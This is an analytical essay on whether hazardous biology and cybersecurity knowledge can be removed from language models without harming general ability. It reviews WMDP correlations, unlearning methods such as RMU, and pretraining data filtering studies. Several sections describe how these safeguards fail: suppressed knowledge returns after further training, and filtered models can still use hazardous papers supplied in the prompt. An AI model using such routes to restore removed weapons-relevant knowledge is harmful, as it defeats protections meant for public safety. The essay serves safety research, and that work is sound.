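A model that is right 80% of the time but always reports 95% confidence has a Brier score of (0.80 − 0.95)² + 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.1825. If its developer lowers the reported confidence to 80%, the first term becomes zero and the score improves to 0.16. The model still gives the same answers, so its accuracy is unchanged. A weaker model that is right 60% of the time, with perfect calibration, scores 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24, which is worse than the first model's score even before the correction. The difference between the two models therefore mostly reflects accuracy, although the improvement within the first model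 came entirely from calibration.

Real models show the same pattern. Across the chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with performance on the Brier score, but only 20.1% with performance on a measure of calibration error alone. After temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence without changing which answer it prefers, Ren and colleagues found a 99.9% correlation between accuracy and Brier performance. Temperature tuning can improve a model's Brier score without making the model more accurate, so the correlation across models does not show that a developer must raise accuracy to improve the score.

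Algebra guarantees that the two parts of the Brier score can change separately. No formula splits a WMDP score into general ability and hazard knowledge, so the comparison can't show that developers can reduce hazard knowledge without reducing general ability. But it does show that even a correlation of 95.5% doesn't rule this out.

Ren and colleagues would rather replace the Brier score than trust researchers to use it only within one model, because researchers easily ignore such norms. They note that early measures of robustness to corrupted inputs controlled for general capability, but follow-up work moved away from these measures. WMDP is open to the same misuse, because a weak model also gets a low hazard score.

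### Could hazard knowledge be inseparable from general ability?

The correlation may be so high because hazard knowledge and general ability are inseparable. If so, the common-cause explanation is irrelevant, and any method that removes the hazard knowledge would also ruin the model's general ability.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how hazardous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning. Unlearning changes parameters that serve both, so it can also make the model worse at ordinary science. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) notes that a dangerous capability can emerge from a combination of harmless pieces of knowledge, in which case there may be no particular text responsible for it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) adds that capabilities are hard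 to define and that many unlearning methods hide the targeted knowledge without removing it.

These arguments suggest that removing hazard knowledge will be difficult, but it could fail in different ways. If shared vocabulary is the problem, a model should also lose some harmless knowledge of virology or chemistry, though its average score over MMLU's 57 subjects might barely change. If dangerous capabilities come from combining harmless knowledge, a model might fail questions about specific facts but still be able to work out some of the answers. Neither of these would mean that lowering hazard knowledge must also lower general ability.

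An experiment could support that stronger claim. With the invented values from earlier, a model with a capability score of 4 has an expected hazard score of 66%. If hazard knowledge and capability are fully inseparable, removing hazard knowledge moves the model down the trend line, so lowering its hazard score to 34% also lowers its capability score to −4. On the scale Ren and colleagues used, that drop is roughly the distance from Llama-3 70B Instruct to Gemma-1.1 2B Instruct. If hazard knowledge is separable from capability, the hazard score could fall to 34% while the capability score stayed close to 4.

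To confirm that the two can't be separated, researchers would need to try many well-designed methods and find that every one lowered both scores together along the line. The failure of a crude method would prove little, since adding random noise to a model's parameters would lower both scores whether or not they were separable. Researchers could check a method by applying it to a harmless subject of similar breadth, such as maritime law. If it could not selectively remove that knowledge either, the method would probably be at fault.

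A single clear success refutes the strong claim for the model and subject tested, provided that the knowledge is really gone. The Zephyr-7B result already counts against the claim, because RMU removed more than four-fifths of the model's measured biology knowledge while lowering its MMLU score by one point. However, Zephyr-7B is only one small model.

The high correlation is only weak evidence that hazard knowledge is inseparable from general ability, because the default recipe would probably produce one in either case. A low correlation would have been strong evidence against the idea, since inseparable abilities would have to be closely correlated. Desai and colleagues found that a single general ability predicts answers to unsafe-behaviour questions nearly as well as separate abilities do. This is also only weak evidence of inseparability, because it describes which questions existing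 models get right, and the pattern could change in a model whose developer had removed one kind of knowledge.

### The opposite mistake

One successful reduction also does not refute the trend, because the trend describes untreated models and a treated model has a different value of *T*. Even though unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's hazard score, the capability score of a new model built by the default recipe is still a good guide to its likely hazard score. The Zephyr-7B result shows only that the new model's developer could have done something to lower that score.

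If many developers adopted such measures, the correlation across all models could collapse without any change in the relation among untreated ones. Suppose again that 26 models are in perfect agreement, and that the developers of the five most capable ones remove their hazard knowledge. Those five drop to the bottom of the hazard ranking. If they keep their order among themselves, each falls 21 places and each of the other 21 models rises five:

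Σd² = 5 × 21² + 21 × 5² = 2,730

The correlation falls from 1 to 0.07, although it is still 1 among the 21 untreated models. Someone who did not know which models had been treated might conclude that capable models had become safe by default. To distinguish that from the effect of treatment, researchers would have to record what each developer did about hazard knowledge and calculate the trend for untreated models separately.

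## Can hazard knowledge be removed from a model that is already trained?

Li and colleagues tested unlearning on three already trained models, the smallest of which was Zephyr-7B. In all three, biology and cybersecurity scores fell most of the way to the level expected from random guessing, while MMLU scores fell by one to four points.

### How CUT and RMU work

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. CUT and RMU both change the activations that hazardous text produces partway through the model, so that later layers can't use them. Both are designed to leave the activations for other text unchanged.

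Training requires two collections of text, a forget text and a retain text. The forget text consists of the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions for biology, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that another AI model had rated as detailed hacking material for cybersecurity. The retain text is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

RMU begins by choosing a random direction *u*, a list of numbers scaled to length one, which stays fixed throughout training. The forget loss is

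forget loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens *t* of the forget text

Here *M(t)* is the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer, *c* sets the size of the target, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences. Lowering this loss moves the activations on hazardous text away from their original values and towards one large, meaningless target. The retain loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, *M₀*:

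retain loss = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens *t* of the retain text

It starts at zero and grows if activations on ordinary text drift. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

A larger α protects ordinary text more strongly. Li and colleagues found that they only needed to compute the loss at one layer and change the weights of that layer and the two before it. To remove two subjects, they alternated between them. In Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 training steps. Activations on harmless biology and computing text stayed near their original size, although the training did not use that text.

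CUT pushed activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to resemble how the model represents a novice. Later tests showed that the direction was unimportant and that the effect came from making the activations larger. RMU therefore uses a random direction of the same size, and it performs as well. So CUT mostly worked by feeding the later layers numbers too large for them to process, rather than by turning an expert into a novice, as it had seemed to do.

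### How far the scores fell

The table gives CUT's results on the first release of WMDP and RMU's on the revised release, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The last two columns are corrected for guessing.

| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Biology retained | MMLU retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 10.6% | 96% |
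| Yi-34B, CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 11.5% | 92% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 16.0% | 97% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 11.3% | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 18.1% | 97% |

For CUT on Zephyr-7B, the share of biology knowledge retained is (29.3 − 25) / (65.5 − 25), or about 11%. The other CUT model also kept about 11% of its measured biology knowledge. Each biology share is uncertain by about six percentage points due to chance alone, which could explain the differences within that column. The difference between the last two columns is far too large to be chance.

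This is a selective reduction, meaning that the hazard score fell much more than the loss of general capability would predict. No plausible trend line would predict a 32-point loss on biology from a one-point loss on MMLU. The models could also still hold a conversation. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade replies, only from 7.33 to 7.10.

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, which trains a model to do badly on the forget text, left 89% of the model's biology knowledge and only 60% of its MMLU knowledge. SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget text, left 65% of the biology knowledge and 47% of the MMLU knowledge. Both methods removed more general knowledge than hazard knowledge. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget text and agree with it elsewhere, was mildly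 selective. It left 49% of the biology knowledge and 79% of the MMLU knowledge. However, the model's MT-Bench score fell to 1.43 with SCRUB and 1.00 with LLMU, at or near the bottom of the scale.

These three methods were not designed to remove a whole field of knowledge. SCRUB came from image classification, and most earlier work on unlearning aimed to erase particular records or facts, often for privacy. If these had been the only methods available, hazard knowledge might have looked inseparable from general ability.

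### What else the models lost

MMLU averages scores across many subjects, so Li and colleagues separately reported the subjects closest to the removed material. The table shows the scores before and after RMU.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
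| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B lost essentially all their measured knowledge of student-level virology and half or more of their knowledge of computer security. They kept most of their knowledge of college biology and computer science. If every subject counted equally, the complete loss of virology would lower Zephyr-7B's MMLU average by only about half a point.

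The loss function helps to explain this. Suppose a hazardous passage and a harmless one produce exactly the same activation, *h₀*. The total loss for that shared activation is ‖h − cu‖² + α‖h − h₀‖², which is smallest at

h = (cu + αh₀) / (1 + α)

With α = 1, the activation moves halfway to the random target, and the model loses both passages. With α = 99, it moves a hundredth of the way, and the model probably keeps both. No value of α makes the model lose one passage and keep the other. Real passages on neighbouring topics rarely have identical activations, but the closer their activations are, the harder it is to move one without moving the other.

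Wikitext makes the problem worse because it contains little specialist virology for the training to preserve. The team had collected harmless biology and computing text to use as retain text, but RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. When the two were similar, training could restore some of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score was 45.8% both before and after RMU removed knowledge of the other two subjects. This is further evidence that RMU is selective, but it doesn't show whether anyone could remove hazardous chemistry knowledge as selectively.

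### How selective unlearning is now

Later tests suggest that RMU is less precise than it first seemed. For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used GPT-5.2 to generate 100 safe questions in each of biology and cybersecurity, on topics next to those in WMDP. The questions covered 25 categories per subject and dealt with matters such as mechanisms and diagnosis. After RMU, Zephyr-7B lost about one point on MMLU and three on high-school and college biology, but its score on the neighbouring biology questions fell from 98% to 47%.

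The team also tested four other methods. NPO and its variant SimNPO train a model to make the forget text less likely. ELM suppresses the words that the model associates with expertise in a subject. OrthoGrad removes from each training step the part that would affect retained text. Correcting their Zephyr-7B biology results for guessing gives these shares:

| Method | WMDP biology retained | Safe neighbouring biology retained | MMLU retained |
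|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 16% | 30% | 97% |
| ELM | 4% | 4% | 82% |
| OrthoGrad | 14% | 15% | 82% |
| NPO | 1% | 1% | 51% |
| SimNPO | 50% | 58% | 66% |

In every row, the model kept only slightly more of the related safe knowledge than of the hazard knowledge. RMU reduced knowledge of hazardous biology much more than knowledge of most MMLU subjects, but only slightly more than knowledge of related safe biology.

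The neighbouring questions have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only AI models checked the biology ones. With 100 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. Before treatment, Zephyr-7B answered 98% of the neighbouring questions correctly, compared with 66% of the WMDP questions, so they are probably easier than the doctoral level the team asked for. The loss is no less serious for that, because the treated model failed even easy questions.

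Unlearning also damages neighbouring knowledge when the forgotten material comes from outside WMDP. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting text at three distances from the forgotten material. In every combination of model and method, the damage was greatest for the nearest text and least for the farthest. The damage also depended on which material was forgotten. Under one method, the most damaging of 100 forget sets did about twice as much harm as the least damaging.

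Even the small drop in MMLU score depends on who applies the method. Diamant and colleagues used the Zephyr-7B model that RMU's developers had published, and it scored 57.6%. Others who trained their own versions got much worse results. In *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues applied seven methods to Zephyr-7B, all of which lowered its biology score to between 25% and 28%. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to between 44% and 53%, with RMU at 49.4%. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), RMU reduced MMLU to 23.0%, no better than guessing.

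The two groups lowered the biology score to about 25%, while the published model scores about 31%, and the last few points may be hard to remove without harming the model's other abilities. Both groups also compared RMU with their own methods, which they had more reason to tune well. A bad result for RMU is therefore weak evidence about the best it can do.

The new method in the null-space study, NSRU, did far better than the older ones beside it. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell from 57.7% to 56.5% and the MMLU subjects closest to biology fell from 64.9% to 63.9%. The general idea behind a null-space method is to allow only weight changes that have no effect on ordinary text. If *W* is a layer's weights and *a* is the input that ordinary text gives it, the change Δ*W* must satisfy

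ΔW·a ≈ 0, so that (W + ΔW)·a ≈ W·a

The results on nearby subjects are better than RMU's, but MMLU subjects are a coarse check. RMU hurt performance on the safe questions closest to the hazardous material, and that damage barely showed in high-school and college biology scores. A one-point loss on nearby subjects therefore doesn't rule out a larger loss on the closest questions.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) traced much of the collateral damage to which parts of the model's activity unlearning changes. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations vary most on hazardous biology text. The strongest directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and even "the". In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text from the same field. Weaker directions were more specific to the hazardous material.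 Older methods concentrated their changes in the strong, shared directions, whereas RepSelect damps those directions before changing the weights.

To compare methods fairly, Sondej and colleagues stopped training once a model's predictions on ordinary text had shifted by a fixed small amount. Under that limit, RepSelect substantially reduced Llama-3.1-8B's hazard knowledge, while RMU and NPO hardly reduced it. RepSelect also kept MMLU scores within 1–2% of the original in all three models tested. However, the biology test was narrow, with only 95 held-out items, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need to scale up to removing broader hazard knowledge.

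Newer methods have improved the trade-off between removing hazard knowledge and keeping general ability, but *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still reported a clear conflict between the two. Current methods can bring a small model's biology score close to chance while lowering its MMLU score by one or two points. Preserving the safe knowledge closest to the hazardous material is harder, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it well.

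### Suppressed or deleted?

Li and colleagues also checked whether the treated models still contained the answers. At every layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct option from the layer's activations. They used half of the biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the team took as evidence that the knowledge had been removed rather than hidden.

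Later work, including *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), has found that unlearning often suppresses knowledge that further training can bring back. Linear probes can miss this knowledge because they read activations, while a model stores what it has learned in its weights. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so the other layers may still hold facts that no longer show up in the scrambled activations.

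A low score need not mean that the knowledge was deleted. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so all the knowledge must still be there. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score only from 58.9% to 58.1%, which is about as selective as RMU.

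Deeb and Roger define deletion precisely, using the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 as an example. Imagine that the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning had truly removed the fact, nobody could tell from the resulting weights which year the model had originally learned. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A WMDP score cannot establish deletion in this sense, because it depends only on which answers the model gives.

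*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, includes a level between suppressing answers and deleting knowledge, at which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that existing methods tended to be either reversible or too destructive. RepSelect is evidence that a method need not be either. Its reductions survived further training better than those of five older methods in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and it did little general damage. But surviving the tests that researchers have tried is a weaker standard than Deeb and Roger's definition.

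The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters more when a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then train the model further, so suppression offers much less protection. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning as the last training step and limit what users do with the model.

Unlearning can lower a model's hazard score far more than its general capability. The trend across models is a relation between scores, so the argument about the correlation holds even if unlearning only suppresses hazard knowledge. The lower score does not show whether a model can keep its general capability with no hazard knowledge left in its weights.

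## What happens when a model is trained without the hazardous text?

Data filtering keeps the model from ever training on the text it removes, so there is no doubt about whether knowledge from that text remains in the weights. Filtering also directly tests the common-cause explanation of the trend. If that explanation is right, removing the hazardous text should lower the hazard score while barely changing other scores.

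Researchers test this by training two models from scratch with the same architecture, size and settings. One is trained on the filtered text, and the other, the paired baseline, is trained on the unfiltered text.

Even this comparison isn't perfect. To train both models for equally long, researchers must replace the removed text with other text or repeat some of the remaining text, and either choice can affect the scores. Chance during training can also affect them, and few teams can afford to repeat each run many times.

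### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public experiment of this kind. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, under a computing contract worth $476,000. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that co-led the work, explains in its summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that the models differed only in their training text, which let the team make causal claims.

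The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, were split evenly between web pages and more specialised material, including scientific papers, Wikipedia and examples of following instructions. The team used more scientific text than usual in this stage so that the unfiltered model would know enough hazardous biology for a reduction from filtering to be visible.

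The filter has up to two steps. The first is a text search that flags every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. To build the blocklist, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers that Li and colleagues had collected as hazardous biology for WMDP. A second pass discarded terms unrelated to biological risk, which left 6,178.

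In an optional next step, a classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document contains hazardous knowledge and puts back those below a threshold of about 1%. A flagged document therefore stays out unless the classifier is almost certain that it is harmless. The classifier is a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents.

The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document it flags, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter is the same in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removes 4.96% of documents. The team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text similar.

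Filtering cost little compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in one training run as

8.32 × parameters × tokens = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²²

The multiplier is higher than the usual six mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. The filter that needed the most compute used the classifier in both stages. Building and running it took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training run's total.

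### How much the filtered models knew

The team measured hazard knowledge with two versions of the WMDP biology questions. For the multiple-choice version, they dropped the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options. The model's answer is whichever of the four options it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

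| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
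| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% |

PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

On the cloze questions, all four filtered models scored within two points of chance, a difference smaller than the sampling error. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so a filtered model could have kept a fifth of the unfiltered model's knowledge without the test clearly detecting it.

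Filtering lowered multiple-choice scores less than cloze scores. After correcting for guessing, the strong filter left 58% of the unfiltered model's measured knowledge and the weak filter left 50%. On the full set of 1,273 questions, the score fell from 52.8% to 39.9% with the strong filter and to 41.2% with the weak one, so the models retained 54% and 58%. According to EleutherAI's summary, the best filters bring WMDP biology scores close to random chance, but this is accurate only for the cloze questions. On multiple-choice questions, filtering removed considerably less knowledge than unlearning with RMU, which left 11% to 18% of measured biology knowledge in the three models Li and colleagues treated.

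Some of the remaining score may come from knowledge of general biology, which can help a model rule out wrong options. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues also suggests this. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers so that their advanced content was wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into training. This should have taught the model nothing true about the subject, yet it often raised the hazard score. The researchers suspect that text with the vocabulary of biology made the model better at exploiting clues in the questions. The filter may also have missed relevant documents, or the model may have worked out some answers from permitted ones. The scores don't show how much each of these contributed.

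The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer exam-style questions. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the hazard questions, but the gap between them stayed close to ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

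The reduction was selective. With the weak filter, the multiple-choice hazard score fell by nine points and MMLU fell by 0.1, a loss of capability too small to explain the drop in the hazard score. All four filtered models scored between 34% and 37%, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual training run.

O'Brien and colleagues report no observed loss in abilities unrelated to biology. However, both models whose annealing stage used the strong filter (the blocklist alone) lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, and EleutherAI acknowledges a slight decline in its summary. Some of the loss may be in MMLU's biology subjects.

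The weak filter's higher average on the four general benchmarks is not evidence that filtering improves a model. Almost all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, where differences of a few points mean little because the paper gives two different scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%.

### What happens after further training

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces. Before any further training, the two performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on cloze questions.

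The filtered models and the model with circuit breaking differed much more when the team trained them further on hazardous biology papers. The model with circuit breaking soon returned to roughly the unfiltered model's score. The filtered models' scores also rose, but were still below the unfiltered model's after 10,000 training steps (about 300 million tokens). The team estimated that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' hazard scores.

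This fits the idea that circuit breaking suppresses knowledge, while filtering keeps the model from learning it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also found, for medical knowledge, that filtering held up better than unlearning under further training. Suppressing the knowledge throughout pretraining held up better still.

However, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models saw in their original training. O'Brien and colleagues write that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, and they expect high-quality hazardous text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. They describe filtered models as resistant but not immune to retraining.

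The explanation for the resistance is also in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference in how fast the filtered and unfiltered models relearn can disappear or reverse for reasons unrelated to the knowledge in either model. If this is right, slow relearning is poor evidence that knowledge is absent. The finding doesn't affect the comparison of scores before further training, which shows that the text caused part of the hazard knowledge.

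### When the information is in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues again used an AI model to help write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, this time based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when they saw only the question (closed-book), but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the abstract (open-book).

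Circuit breaking hindered this because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, whatever its source. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. No combination protected the model when the team both trained it further and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper could also read it themselves, so the model adds less. But a novice might need the model to explain the paper, and the filtered models could still read and apply it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could also make use of this ability by giving only approved biologists access to a database of sensitive papers.

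Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models were only slightly harder than unfiltered ones to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and in another test they complied more readily. The team suggests that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, but that a model doesn't need any particular fact to be willing to comply. That would help explain why hazard knowledge can be separated from general ability.

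### Anthropic's experiment

At about the same time, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without. They drew the filtered training set from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of documents.

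The team compared six ways of recognising hazardous documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model than the others they used. Claude did best on a set of test documents but cost too much to run over the whole training collection. So they chose a small model they had fine-tuned for the job, which did almost as well.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude review what the small model flagged. The language model trained on text filtered this way had a slightly higher hazard score than the one trained without any filter. They suggest that real documents differ from the test documents, which an AI model had written. Measuring a filter's accuracy on labelled examples is evidently a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered text and measuring what it learns.

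With the chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. That is a fall of 2.9 percentage points. The team describes it as a 33% reduction, because it measures from the 25% that guessing would score:

share retained = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 67%

Both descriptions are correct. The test score fell by 2.9 points, which removed 33% of the model's margin over chance. Accuracy itself did not fall by a third, which would have taken it to about 22%, below chance. The 33% figure is more useful for comparing models with different starting scores, but it can make a small change sound large if the reader doesn't know where the model started.

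The model's score was very low even before filtering. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly, a score of 33.7% means it knew about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means about 8%. The experiment shows that filtering can remove some of the little that a weak model knows, but not what filtering would do to a model that knows most of the answers. If GPT-4, which scored 82.2% on the biology questions, lost the same share of its margin above chance, it would still score about 63%, though a more capable model might lose a different share.

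Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general ability on MMLU, its chemistry and biology questions, ordinary prose, code, or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. When they made the filter more aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

O'Brien has described Anthropic's results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, and the figures support this. Compared with training on unfiltered text, Anthropic's model retained 67% of its measured hazard knowledge, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* retained 54% to 58% on the full set of biology questions. In both experiments, removing the hazardous text lowered the hazard score substantially but the general score very little.

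O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist from WMDP's collection of papers, and Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on answers to WMDP questions when choosing a filter. Their filters may therefore be better at removing what WMDP covers than hazard knowledge in general.

### How much ordinary biology has to go?

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that developers must either leave some dangerous text in the training data or remove some useful text along with the dangerous text. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* leans heavily towards removal. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents in the team's tests, but it also flagged a great deal of harmless text. Llama 3.3 judged about 75,000 of the flagged web documents and classed only 11% as hazardous.

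Even the weak filter, which included a classifier, removed an article on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a page about a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from copying. Removing the first two probably had little effect on the model's knowledge of biology, but the filter also removed research on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, which is the kind of knowledge a medical user would want. A classifier that required stronger evidence, with a threshold of 50% instead of 1%, would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

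An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has since explained why the company did not choose filtering as its main defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and the employee expected that it would work only if it removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected AI systems that can search for information to depend less and less on what they had learned in training. The company preferred separate classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

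A *Deep Ignorance* co-author replied that this account left out the evidence needed to judge it. Anthropic had not reported how much hazardous and neighbouring knowledge the models lost, how sophisticated the filters were, or whether the tests were exams or practical tasks. Nor was it clear how much Anthropic had tested and how much it had extrapolated. In the co-author's experience, the choice of replacement text matters a great deal, and replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text prevents most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

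The co-author also suggested that a company could avoid much of the trade-off by making two models. Most people would use one trained on filtered text, and only registered users, such as biologists, would have access to a copy trained further on the removed material.

Others in the exchange questioned whether precise filtering is possible even in principle. A sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from the science it does know, as the people who first discovered them did. Nobody offered an experiment showing this. Another argument was that if a company has to monitor what its model looks up anyway, that monitoring makes filtering unnecessary. This argument is much weaker for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't monitor a copy running on someone else's computer.

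The two sides partly use different standards. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a filter can lower the hazard score a lot while barely affecting MMLU. Anthropic wanted enough assurance that a much more capable model would not help someone make a weapon, even with search tools. A filter can meet the lower standard and fail the higher one, and the open-book results suggest that it would.

Published evidence on how much legitimate biology knowledge a model keeps after filtering is limited. It comes from MMLU's biology questions, which largely missed the damage that RMU did to safe neighbouring topics. Running the tests that Diamant and colleagues used for RMU on filtered models would show whether filtering is more precise than RMU. Other researchers could do this because the *Deep Ignorance* models are public.

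### What developers disclose about released models

Several developers say that they filter training text for safety, but they give few details. OpenAI says in the model card for gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, that it reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, since a fact that appears in many papers will usually survive in the remaining half.

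In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic mentions data cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". This description doesn't specify what the classifiers were used to detect.

The developer Reflection AI is more specific about Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that it released in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data from the pretraining text. Its description of this filtering doesn't mention biology, and the company leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future models.

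Developers of specialised biology models have described their exclusions more concretely. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

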